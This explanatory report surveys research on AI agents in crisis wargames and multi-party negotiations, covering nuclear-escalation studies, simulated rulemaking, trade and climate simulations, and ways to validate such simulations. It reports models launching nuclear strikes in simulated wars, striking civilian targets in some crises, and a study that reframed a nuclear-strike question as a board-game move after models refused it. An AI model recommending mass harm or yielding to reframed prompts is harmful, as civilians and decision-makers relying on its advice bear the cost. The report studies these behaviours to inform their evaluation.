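They had "just a few runs each" of these three cases and say they cannot tell what caused the difference from Payne's results. Their game had no set goal and no menu of moves, and either difference could matter. If "a few" means three and every run of a case ended the same way, the chance of all three nuclear games falling in the one case with a goal would be 1 in 84. The pattern is worth taking seriously, but it comes from a single border dispute.

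League and Dawson could conclude a little more about the menu than they do. By their account, players wrote free text in all three cases, so the format cannot explain why the last one went nuclear. Free text did not restrain Red once Red had a goal. The games do not show whether a menu would have made the escalation worse.

### What the goal and the rules contribute

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied how badly a player needed to escalate to win. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, against Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. Touchent told the models in the prompt that Alpha's leadership expected them to win. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model chose only the last move, on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch).

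In English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 launched 90% of the time when Alpha was losing and had no other way to win, but never when the sides were level or Alpha was already winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of runs when Alpha was losing, 93% when the sides were level and 40% when Alpha was winning. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched in every English run, even when victory was already assured. So some models' choices depended on whether Alpha needed to launch to win, while others took the safest route to victory regardless.

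The same models behaved very differently in another test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. For each scenario, the models chose a recommendation from a short list, with no earlier rounds of play. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

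Three models appear in both studies: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of its escalation answers and no escalation in 58%. In Touchent's game, it launched a nuclear strike in 53% of English runs when Alpha was already winning and in every run otherwise. A fixed tendency to choose nuclear weapons cannot explain this difference. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the goal, because Touchent also ruled out retaliation and, after some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, presented the decision as a move in a board game.

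*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) provides the controlled test of a deadline that Payne's tournament lacks. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best if it attacks alone, next best if neither attacks, worse if both attack, and worst if only the other attacks. In a single round, attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does, and only the prospect of more peaceful rounds gives an agent a reason to wait.

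If both sides know that round ten is the last, each can expect the other to attack in it. Neither then gains anything by keeping the peace in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. When the agents did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war, compared with 100% when they knew it would last ten rounds. The actual limit was ten rounds in both cases, so only the agents' knowledge differed. Adding a third player to the open-ended game raised the share from 65% to 81.3%, while letting two players exchange public messages lowered it to 42.5%. Sonnet avoided war in every open-ended game between two players but went to war in every game with a known end.

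The deadline works differently here than in Payne's tournament, where losing players gambled as time ran out. In Chupilkin's games with a known last round, three-quarters of the wars began in the first round, and some agents wrote out their reasoning backward from the last round before attacking. Attacking is the textbook strategy for that game, so a war rate of 100% reflects the payoffs more than any aggression in the models. The ministry could therefore make its simulated winter harsher by telling its agents which round is the last.

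Removing goals had a weaker effect in the one multi-agent study that measured it across several models. Rivera and colleagues reran the neutral scenario without national goals on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any model, though GPT-3.5 committed fewer violent and nuclear acts. The agents still read about their nations' past disputes, which may have suggested goals to them.

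### What the menu contributes

Players in Payne's simulations never used the eight concessions on the escalation ladder, so a shortage of peaceful options cannot explain the results. A menu might still encourage escalation by showing a player ten nuclear options every turn, even when the player would not otherwise have thought of one.

To check their list of answer options, Jensen and colleagues asked a sample of the questions again, adding "None of the above" and space for another proposal. Models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Only one of the 40 proposals had a nuclear element. Two experts compared each proposal with the model's usual answer to the same question, and in 28 cases at least one expert judged the two equivalent. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or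 cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful.

This suggests that a menu pushes models slightly towards force, at least when they answer a single question. Most of the proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them. All 14 proposals in arms control offered to cooperate if the other side did something in return. The menu, which listed only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", left out this kind of conditional offer, which may be what ends a crisis.

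### What the training text contributes

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the texts the models were trained on. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats and resolve. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would, and officials' private doubts seldom appear in training data. Little of the literature explains how to accept a defeat. Rivera and colleagues raised a similar possibility in 2024.

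Panda and Reddie, who both work on nuclear wargaming, admit that this is only a plausible account. They ask fellow strategists to write more about backing down, partly so that future models will be trained on it. More broadly, they object that a game without people produces data about language models but none about human judgement. They would prefer to have models draft scenarios and assist human players.

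There is good evidence that learned associations affect models' choices. Jensen and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed only the name of the country asking for advice. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. The difference must come from what the models had learned about those countries. It is not necessarily a mistake, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

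Touchent's most surprising result supports the same conclusion. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. Telling it to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Touchent suspects the difference arises because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, although no model's reasoning mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Five of the nine models launched readily in every language.

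None of this establishes Panda and Reddie's particular claim that writing about deterrence crowds out writing about restraint. To test it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, or give one model extra training on crises that ended peacefully, and then replay the same game.

Training after the reading stage also matters. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that a deadline overcame the reluctance. Panda and Reddie reverse Payne's hypothesis, writing as if the training had caused the escalation. Rivera and colleagues' results fit Payne's version better, because GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, used them often.

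### What the absence of fear contributes

Payne also wonders whether the taboo on nuclear weapons depends on dread. Kennedy and Khrushchev were frightened in 1962, and a language model has no loved ones to fear for. John Emery's 2021 study of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, which Rivera and colleagues cite, found that heavily computerised games were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery's explanation was that players have to feel the weight of a decision. If he is right, changing the models' training data would only partly reduce escalation.

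The effect of fear is hard to test because describing the stakes in a prompt does not make a model feel them. Rivera and colleagues told some agents that the exercise was purely a simulation with no effect on human lives. If low stakes caused the violence, this instruction should have increased it, but GPT-3.5 became, if anything, less violent. The researchers also tried warning agents that a nuclear strike on their nation would shut them down permanently, but this made no clear difference.

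Describing higher stakes can even make models more likely to escalate. Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger, followed by one that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT and GLM, a Chinese model, and did not fall significantly for any model. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the mention of the strike may have caused the increase, rather than the higher stakes.

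More promisingly, Touchent found that in the English runs where Alpha was already winning, Sonnet 4.6 launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning mentioned moral or human consequences and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This is only a correlation, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together. An experiment could test whether such reasoning affects the decision by requiring an agent to estimate the number of dead before every move.

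### Civilian targets and the choice of model

A crisis can also get worse without anyone using more powerful weapons. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish between military and civilian targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all broke that rule across 90 simulated crises, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall's measure of the civilian harm that models would tolerate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An escalation ladder can miss this harm because an air strike on a hospital may rank the same as one on an airbase.

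A model family's restraint in one study does not reliably carry over to another, so the ministry cannot count on avoiding escalation by choosing a model with a peaceful reputation. Gemini 2.5 was more careful than LLaMA 3.1 in Drinkall's simulations, but Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war in Payne's. Claude models escalated relatively little in Rivera and colleagues' experiment, started the fewest wars in Chupilkin's and never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Yet in Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, more than either rival.

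Some of this may reflect differences between model versions. Rivera and colleagues used models from 2023, and Drinkall used models from 2024 and 2025. Payne, Chupilkin, Jensen and colleagues, and Touchent mostly used models released between 2025 and early 2026, and newer models had overtaken these by the end of 2026. Payne wants to track the same behaviour across model generations and says some follow-up work is under way.

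Even a single version of a model can give inconsistent answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The quickest way to make progress would be for one team to run the same crisis under every combination of the two differences that League and Dawson identify: with or without a set goal, and with a menu or free text. Existing studies already cover all four combinations.

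| | Menu of moves | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| **No set goal** | Rivera and colleagues, rerun without goals: average score unchanged, fewer severe acts by GPT-3.5 | League and Dawson, first two cases: no war |
| **Set goal** | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games | League and Dawson, third case: nuclear use |

The cells can't be compared directly because the teams used different crises and rules, and Rivera and colleagues' models were several years older than Payne's. An experiment that held everything else constant could separate the possible causes. If the goal drives escalation, violence should appear in both cells of the bottom row, whatever the format. If the menu drives it, violence should appear in both cells of the left-hand column. Violence only in the bottom-left cell would mean that escalation takes both. If violence appeared in all four cells, the most likely causes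 would be the training text and the absence of fear, and it would be worth repeating the game in Japanese or with a retrained model.

About 20 runs per cell would usually be enough to detect a drop in nuclear use from 50% to 10%. Detecting a drop from 95% to 75% would take closer to 50 runs. Somebody has to classify moves written as free text, preferably without knowing which cell they came from, but there is seldom doubt about whether a nuclear weapon went off.

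Payne's rule that the more aggressive move gains territory should be tested separately. The code is public, so another team could remove the rule, rerun the tournament and see whether any agent makes a concession, which none did in the original.

The ministry could run the four-way comparison on its blackout game and count how often the neighbouring state cuts its exports. With 20 runs per condition, it would need 80 runs, fewer than the 100 it was planning.

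## How AI agents bargain over a rule or an agreement

The models in Payne's nuclear tournament never made a concession. A regulator and an industry that never conceded would agree on a rule only if one side's opening offer was acceptable to the other. Yet *The Agentic State* proposes that a city's agent bargain with firms' agents over emissions, and a ministry that uses agents to rehearse talks needs some that can make concessions. In the most detailed experiment on this so far, whether agents conceded depended mainly on what notes they kept.

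### Limits, fallbacks and the range of deals

Suppose a regulator and an industry are negotiating a yearly cap on emissions. The cap is the **issue**. The regulator wants a low cap and will accept at most 60,000 tonnes, while the industry wants a high one and needs at least 50,000. These figures are their **limits**. Both sides prefer any cap between 50,000 and 60,000 tonnes to no deal, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement.

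Both sides gain from a cap of 52 or 58, but the regulator prefers 52 and the industry prefers 58, so each has a reason to exaggerate its limit. If the industry insists on 62 and the regulator on 48, and neither backs down, the talks fail even though eleven whole-number caps would have satisfied both.

The limits depend on the **fallback**, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose the law lets the regulator impose a cap of 55 at no cost, and both sides know it. The regulator has no reason to accept a higher cap and the industry has no reason to accept a lower one, so the range shrinks to 55. If imposing the cap would lead to a court case that each side would concede 3 points to avoid, the range widens to between 52 and 58. The range can disappear if the two sides expect different rulings. An industry that expects the judges to raise the cap to 62 will insist on at least 59,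 but a regulator that expects them to uphold 55 will accept at most 58.

Adding a second issue can make a deal possible when no value of the first is acceptable to both sides. Suppose the regulator will accept at most 45 and the industry still needs at least 50, but they can also negotiate the starting date. A two-year delay is worth 10 points to the industry, so with the delay it would accept 40. The regulator loses only 3 points from the delay, so it would accept up to 42, and they can settle on 41. To find such a trade, each side has to work out what the other cares about, and someone has to propose it.

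### Fifteen turns and almost no deals

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, tested whether AI agents could reach a deal in a simulation of negotiated rulemaking, an American practice in which an agency brings the affected parties together to agree on a rule before adopting it. Each negotiation has five agents, one of which plays the authority.

In one case, a Capital Markets Authority wants to limit banks' trading on their own account. It negotiates five issues at once with a large bank that has about $5 billion in revenue to defend, an investment bank, a trade association that wants clear exemptions, and a public interest group that wants tighter definitions. Another case is the same except that the industry presents a united front through the trade association. In the last case, which resembles the blackout game, a grid authority negotiates with manufacturers, data-centre and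 telecom operators, utilities, and a coalition for essential services over who loses power first in an emergency.

A negotiation lasts at most fifteen turns. One agent moves per turn, so each gets about three. On its turn, an agent reads its ranked objectives, the points it must not give up, and the last five turns. It then chooses one of five moves (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and adds a short public explanation. Every prompt includes a warning that the authority will settle whatever is still open after the last turn, "based on positions taken".

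A fixed rule classifies the ending from the last ten turns. A compromise requires at least 30% of the moves to be concessions, made by at least two agents. A consensus requires at least 80% to be supports or concessions, and every move in the final round to be one or the other. If the moves meet neither standard, the authority decides. The rule counts how moves are labelled and ignores the terms proposed, so agents whose positions converged would not count as agreeing if they kept labelling their moves "counter".

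Andric ran each case fifteen times per model under up to three conditions. In the plain condition, agents simply chose their moves. In the reasoning condition, Andric turned on the model's built-in reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem privately before answering. In the third condition, each agent kept a private record instead, rewriting five short entries before every move: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the issues still open. The table shows how many runs ended in agreement across the three cases.

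| Model | Plain | Built-in reasoning | Self-written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | no such mode | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| All | 1 of 180 | 0 of 135 | 141 of 180 |

Without the record, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with the authority deciding. Reasoning changed how the agents negotiated but not the result. In the grid case, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, formed partial coalitions, traded exemptions and took a different path every time. But every run ended with at least one party still rejecting another's central demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. GPT-5.2's agents, by contrast, countered on all 225 turns of each case. An official who read a few of DeepSeek's transcripts would probably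 have thought the simulation was working well, and would have noticed the problem only by comparing how the runs ended.

None of the 135 runs ended in agreement, but 2 of 45 did when Andric reran DeepSeek's reasoning cases with more room to think. The software can also record technical errors as failed negotiations. During an outage, GPT-5.2 returned only errors for a whole batch of grid negotiations. The software entered each error as "oppose", so the batch showed 15 failures out of 15, just as valid batches had. Andric discarded it and ran the case again. In the reasoning runs Andric kept, changing every faulty move into a concession would have turned at most 3 of the 15 failures in any one case into agreements.

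### What the record contributed

Andric then tested, mostly with Gemini, what made the record work. More space to write, free-form private thinking, more randomness in the model's answers, and notebooks on other subjects, such as the progress of the meeting, did not help. A version of the record without the vocabulary of concessions worked as well as the original, with 10 compromises in 10 runs, so that wording was not what prompted the agents to concede.

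In one test, agents received ready-made notes. All 15 runs failed, and all 225 moves were counteroffers. Andric concludes that agents have to write the notes themselves.

That goes further than the test allows. The ready-made notes were a software-compiled summary of which agents had softened and how many turns were left. They contained less than the five entries, and Andric tried them on only one model and one case. Also, when no agent has softened, every agent reads this in the summary on every turn, which is unlikely to encourage any of them to go first. A fairer test would have a second copy of the model write all five entries and give them to the agent that moves. If that agent still never settled, the likely explanation would be that it hadn't written the entries itself.

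The ministry has reason to be uncomfortable, because five lines in a prompt can turn a simulated negotiation from certain failure into near-certain success, even when the parties, interests and deadline stay the same.

### The best move and the human move

Developers mostly build reasoning modes to help models find correct answers. Andric calls a model in this role a solver, and contrasts it with a sampler, which reproduces the spread of plausible human behavior. In the talks over the emissions cap, a solver playing the industry would look for the offer most likely to get it close to 60. A sampler would get close to 60 in some runs, misjudge the regulator in others, sometimes accept 51 late at night because the delegation was tired, and occasionally reject a good deal.

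A ministry deciding what to offer needs a solver, a model that looks for the best move. To predict how the industry will respond, it needs a sampler, a model that reproduces how people actually behave, including their mistakes. A stronger solver may be no better at this. Turning up a model's randomness is no substitute for a sampler either, because random wording is not the same as human misjudgement. Andric varied that setting widely, and the type of ending never changed.

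Studies that Andric cites found that negotiated rulemaking in the United States reaches full consensus in roughly a third of proceedings. If simulated talks failed as often, fifteen failures in a row would happen about once in 440 attempts. The real rate is only a rough guide, because Andric's cases are invented and the definition of agreement differs, but no documented kind of negotiation among several parties fails every time.

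None succeeds every time either, and Andric counts this against the record, because Gemini's agents compromised so reliably with it that they were also poor stand-ins for people. GPT-5.2 with the record agreed in 5 of 15 runs when the industry was divided, which matches the American figure exactly. The match may well be luck, since GPT-5.2 agreed in 13 of 15 runs of the grid case.

### Was holding out rational?

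A sceptic could say that the agents were right not to settle. If nobody loses anything when the authority decides open questions, a negotiated deal has little to offer the parties, just as it has little to offer the regulator and the industry when a cap of 55 can be imposed without loss. Because the authority goes by "positions taken", a concession on turn fourteen might only weaken a party's case. The authority has even less reason to give way, since it will decide the matter anyway.

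Andric tested simple hand-written strategies on the first case under the same rules, without a language model. Agents that conceded more readily as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Agents agreed in 13 runs when some random moves were added to that strategy, and also in 13 when they used a mixture of strategies. Agents that settled once they had seen others soften enough agreed in 7. Agents never agreed when they always countered or when they waited for somebody else to concede first.

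The scripted runs prove that the rules permit agreement, but not that the parties benefit from agreeing. The agents conceded because Andric scripted them to. Parties in these cases have ranked objectives but no point values, so nobody can calculate whether the bank did better by conceding than it would have under the authority's decision. A party that refused to concede while the others did might have done best.

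The record is better evidence against the sceptic. Adding it did not change the fallback or the deadline, yet agreements rose from 1 in 180 to 141 in 180. If holding out had been a sound response to the incentives, it would still have been one when the agents took notes. So at least one of the two patterns, holding out or agreeing, comes from the prompt rather than the situation, though the experiment cannot show which. It would help to put a value on every outcome. Andric could then make the authority's decision worse for the agents step by step, and see whether those without a record began to settle when it was in their interest.

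### Trade deals with consequences

Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) measured outcomes numerically in *TradeWar*. Their simulation, from October, has six fictional countries that trade products such as cobalt and machinery over five years. Each country knows its own shortages and targets and can see everyone's tariffs, but has to guess how badly the others need a deal. Once a year, pairs of countries can negotiate tariffs and each supplier's share of a country's imports for up to 50 rounds.

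After the agents reach a deal in conversation, software translates it into exact terms, rejects any that are impossible, and sends the rest to both sides to sign. Signed terms also affect other countries. If an importer grants one supplier 30% of its market for a product, the remaining suppliers divide the other 70% in proportion to their earlier shares. Exporters can also promise more than they can produce. An exporter with capacity for 100 units and orders for 80 and 70 would deliver about 53 and 47 if it gave both customers equal priority.

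Each country tries to raise its own Economic Health Index, scored from 0 to 100. Growth and the trade balance count for 20% each, and unemployment, inflation, export targets and import targets for 15% each. A trade surplus lowers the score as much as a deficit of the same size, so a country gains nothing from the surpluses that some real governments pursue.

TACTIC, an agent design by Kong and colleagues, stores the results of past deals, keeps a profile of each counterpart, and plans its offers in advance. It reached agreement 85% of the time with an average score of 68.8, compared with 75% and 57.1 for agents told only to reason step by step.

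Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their averages support a weaker conclusion, that the rate doesn't show how large the differences in value are. The five types of agent they tested, including one that moved at random, ranked in the same order on both measures. But TACTIC agreed only 5 percentage points more often than agents with an ordinary memory of the game, and scored 8.6 points higher.

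In the log of an early game, a manufacturing country run by TACTIC asked a neighbour for a larger share of the neighbour's vehicle imports and got almost nothing. The unmet part of its vehicle export target fell only from 18% to 17%. In a later game, with that failure in memory, it asked for a modest share of the machinery market and a small tariff cut. The neighbour signed, and the unmet part of the machinery target fell from 22% to 9%. Over 20 consecutive games, TACTIC's score rose from about 58 to 73, while a version that kept no memory between games reached 65. As in Andric's experiment, the agents' notes mattered a great deal, but here the notes included the results of their deals.

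All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was well out of date by the time the study appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models would achieve. The study also leaves out politics, since signed terms take effect automatically and Kong and colleagues describe no stage at which a parliament has to approve them. A ratification requirement would further limit which deals are possible. In the emissions example, if a legislature rejected any cap above 52, the range would shrink from 50–60 to 50–52, and a negotiator who did not know this could sign a deal at 56 that never came into force.

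### Climate promises and the penalty for breaking them

TradeWar carries out every agreement its countries sign. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) uses another simulation from October to study the harder case of a promise that a country can break. Its agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error which choices bring the highest reward. They are not language models and do not talk.

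Four identical countries play through the years 2016 to 2085. Each year, every country first proposes deals to the others, offering some effort to cut methane emissions and asking for some in return. It then accepts or rejects the proposals it has received. Finally, it chooses how much to actually do about energy, methane and land use, and how much to invest in protection against climate damage. A fast approximation of an existing climate model calculates the temperature from the emissions.

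A country's reward is always negative, because it is the sum of its costs with a minus sign in front:

reward = −(climate damage + cost of policy + penalty for broken promises)

Climate damage grows with the fourth power of warming, so 1.55 °C does about 24% more damage than 1.47 °C. Every country benefits when one cuts emissions, but only that country pays for the cuts, so each is tempted to do less. To measure this temptation, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues had all four countries make the same fixed effort, then let one do less. At medium climate damage, that country's reward rose by 0.09, while each of the other three lost 0.09.

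The team then varied the penalty for breaking an accepted promise and trained the agents three times at each level. The table gives the ranges at medium climate damage. The joint reward excludes the penalties, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Penalty | Joint reward | Peak warming since 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 °C |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C |
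| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 °C |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C |
| Fixed equal effort, for comparison | −87.12 | 1.51 °C |

Promises without a penalty for breaking them did little good, and the countries ended up worse off than if they had all made the same fixed effort. With a low penalty they did better than that, but still broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. With a medium penalty they broke none. A high penalty made them wary of promising much, and the average effort they accepted never rose above 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.83 under the medium penalty.

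Moll-Elsborg and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between enforcing an agreement and getting countries to join it. But warming peaked at almost the same level under the high penalty as under the medium one, so the countries were cutting emissions they had not promised to cut. Early in training, when they were still being fined for broken promises, they may have learned to cut emissions, and then kept doing so after they stopped making ambitious promises. Three runs per penalty level are too few to tell, but a record of promises and emissions at each stage of training would help.

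The simulation also imposes the fine automatically. In the real world, a government has to impose a sanction, usually harms itself by doing so, and may prefer not to act. The Paris Agreement has no central sanctions and relies on transparency and reputation. The simulated deals need no ratification by a legislature, involve only two countries each, and cover only methane. The four countries are equally rich and equally exposed to climate damage, which removes most of what real climate talks are about. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and claim only qualitative lessons about mechanisms.

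### Real negotiations

No public account found so far describes an AI agent making or accepting an offer on behalf of a government, whether in negotiating a treaty or drafting a regulation. Governments seldom publish how they negotiate, so it may have happened without being reported. In all the documented uses, AI agents help prepare for negotiations and people do the bargaining.

The clearest example is NegotiateCOP, which three German ministries and the development agency GIZ built for the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. According to BMZ Digital.Global's *Small delegations, big impact*, it searches thousands of documents that countries have submitted, picks out their demands and red lines, compares their positions and answers questions. It is meant for small delegations that cannot read everything. In *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30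 climate talks*, Delgado (2025) quotes Johannes Jacob, a data scientist with the German delegation, who spoke of "leveling the playing field". The tool was still a prototype at the conference. In the emissions example, it can help a delegation guess the other side's limit, but it does not make offers.

In Bonn in July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries used AI that interviewed them about their priorities, brought up neglected viewpoints and looked for common ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports that coordination took 60% less time and that 91% of participants discovered something they would otherwise have missed. The founders of ComplexChaos, which supplied the technology, wrote the article. They do not state how many people answered or how they measured the time saved, and they do not report that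 any country changed its position in the formal talks.

Officials closer to high-stakes talks describe similar uses of AI. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said in November 2026 that one can ask an AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make it better reflect Russia's position, according to the Russian news report *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (АПН, 2026). In Washington, CSIS hurried to finish a language model for negotiators as peace talks over Ukraine began. Its developers gave it 374 peace agreements and ceasefires, along with data from 45 experts who had played a game about ending the war, according to The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*. Neither account describes negotiators offering a model's proposal to the other side.

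Using AI agents to play the other delegations is still mostly an idea in diplomacy. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat, writes in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that colleagues typically paste a draft resolution into a chatbot, ask for a summary and close the tab. Pérez-Hernández would like them to test the draft on agents trained on each delegation's past positions and votes, to see which phrases provoke objections before committing to them in public. The essay recommends starting with low-stakes pilots. Andric's results suggest checking in such a pilot whether the simulated delegations ever agree and whether they ever fail to.

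Walmart uses a chatbot from Pactum to renegotiate terms with smaller suppliers in several countries. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* reports that the chatbot has reached a deal in most of its negotiations. Such software is easier to introduce in a purchasing department than in a foreign ministry because a company can set the bot's limits in money, can keep the existing contract or find another supplier if talks fail, and does not need a parliament to ratify the deal.

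## Whether the simulations match real people and real outcomes

In Andric's experiment, the transcripts of DeepSeek's grid negotiations were plausible, but it was implausible that every negotiation failed. People who call a simulation realistic may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Test | What the ministry would do | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Ask people who know the field whether the transcripts ring true | Using the simulation for training and discussion |
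| Repetition | Run the same game again and compare | Treating a result as more than a fluke of one run |
| Human match | Have people play the same game and compare their choices | Letting agents stand in for those players |
| Prediction | Compare the output with what later happened | Basing plans on the result |

A simulation's **fidelity** is how closely the spread of its simulated behaviour matches that of the real people or institutions. Comparing its results with human behaviour or testing its predictions measures fidelity, but judging whether the results are plausible or repeating the simulation does not.

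### Plausibility

Many published simulations are tested only for plausibility. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review of 35 social simulations with language models, of which 22 used believability as their main evidence. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites the same review and reports that 15 relied on believability alone.

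Le and colleagues also provide an example of what this kind of check can miss. They had agents play companies involved in a 2024 US pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. The agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other, which would have seemed plausible to anyone who follows the industry. In fact, the two were among six firms that contributed separately to the federal programme, with $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft.

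A believable agent is also weak evidence that the simulation around it is accurate, and *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* finds that people often confuse the two. In the blackout game, the hospital director could sound realistic even if the adjudicator got the diesel consumption wrong.

Experts are still worth asking because they catch faults, as the attachés did in Wolfe's Arctic game, but they are less able to confirm that none remain. Worman and Rooney (2025), two political scientists at RAND, see a use for AI in wargames where other tools can cross-check the results. They warn that having AI impersonate an enemy decision-maker risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge".

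### Repetition

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth measured how much the models' free-text advice varies. In 2024 they briefed five models on a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the American president should do. In each simulation they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

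The researchers' software converts each word into numbers that represent its meaning in context, matches it with the closest word in the other answer, and combines the matches into a similarity score. The inconsistency score is 1 minus the similarity score, averaged over all pairs of answers, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the measure, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

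All five models scored far above what synonyms or reordering would explain. In one pair of answers that scored 0.73, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now in one answer, and in the other it advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannon. It proposed going to the United Nations in both, so answers with a high score can still overlap.

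Turning down the models' randomness reduced the inconsistency, but even at the minimum setting, rewording the briefing without changing its meaning changed the advice. Two officials will rarely phrase a question the same way, so they could get different advice.

These models are old, but newer ones are also inconsistent. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), a finance study from November, three recent models analysed the same data more than once. Two runs of the same model reached opposite yes-or-no conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

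A simulation should vary as much as people do and in the same ways, even though inconsistency is a clear fault in an adviser. One way to check this is to compare many simulated runs with many real cases. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 simulated months of an online forum with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real site Voat. The ministry can't check a blackout simulation this way because it doesn't have 30 real national blackouts to compare it with.

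More capable models may not simulate people more accurately. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Such a model would give more consistent results when a simulation is repeated, but it could match human behaviour less closely.

Comparisons between conditions tend to replicate better than raw percentages. The four models in Chupilkin's conflict games went to war at very different rates, but all four did so more often when the last round was announced. The ministry could therefore put more trust in a finding that an early warning delays a halt in exports than in a finding that exports stop in 70% of runs.

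### Human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. Shrivastava and colleagues adapted their Taiwan Strait crisis from this game. On the first move, each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, the team had to plan a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The two moves offered 21 actions in total.

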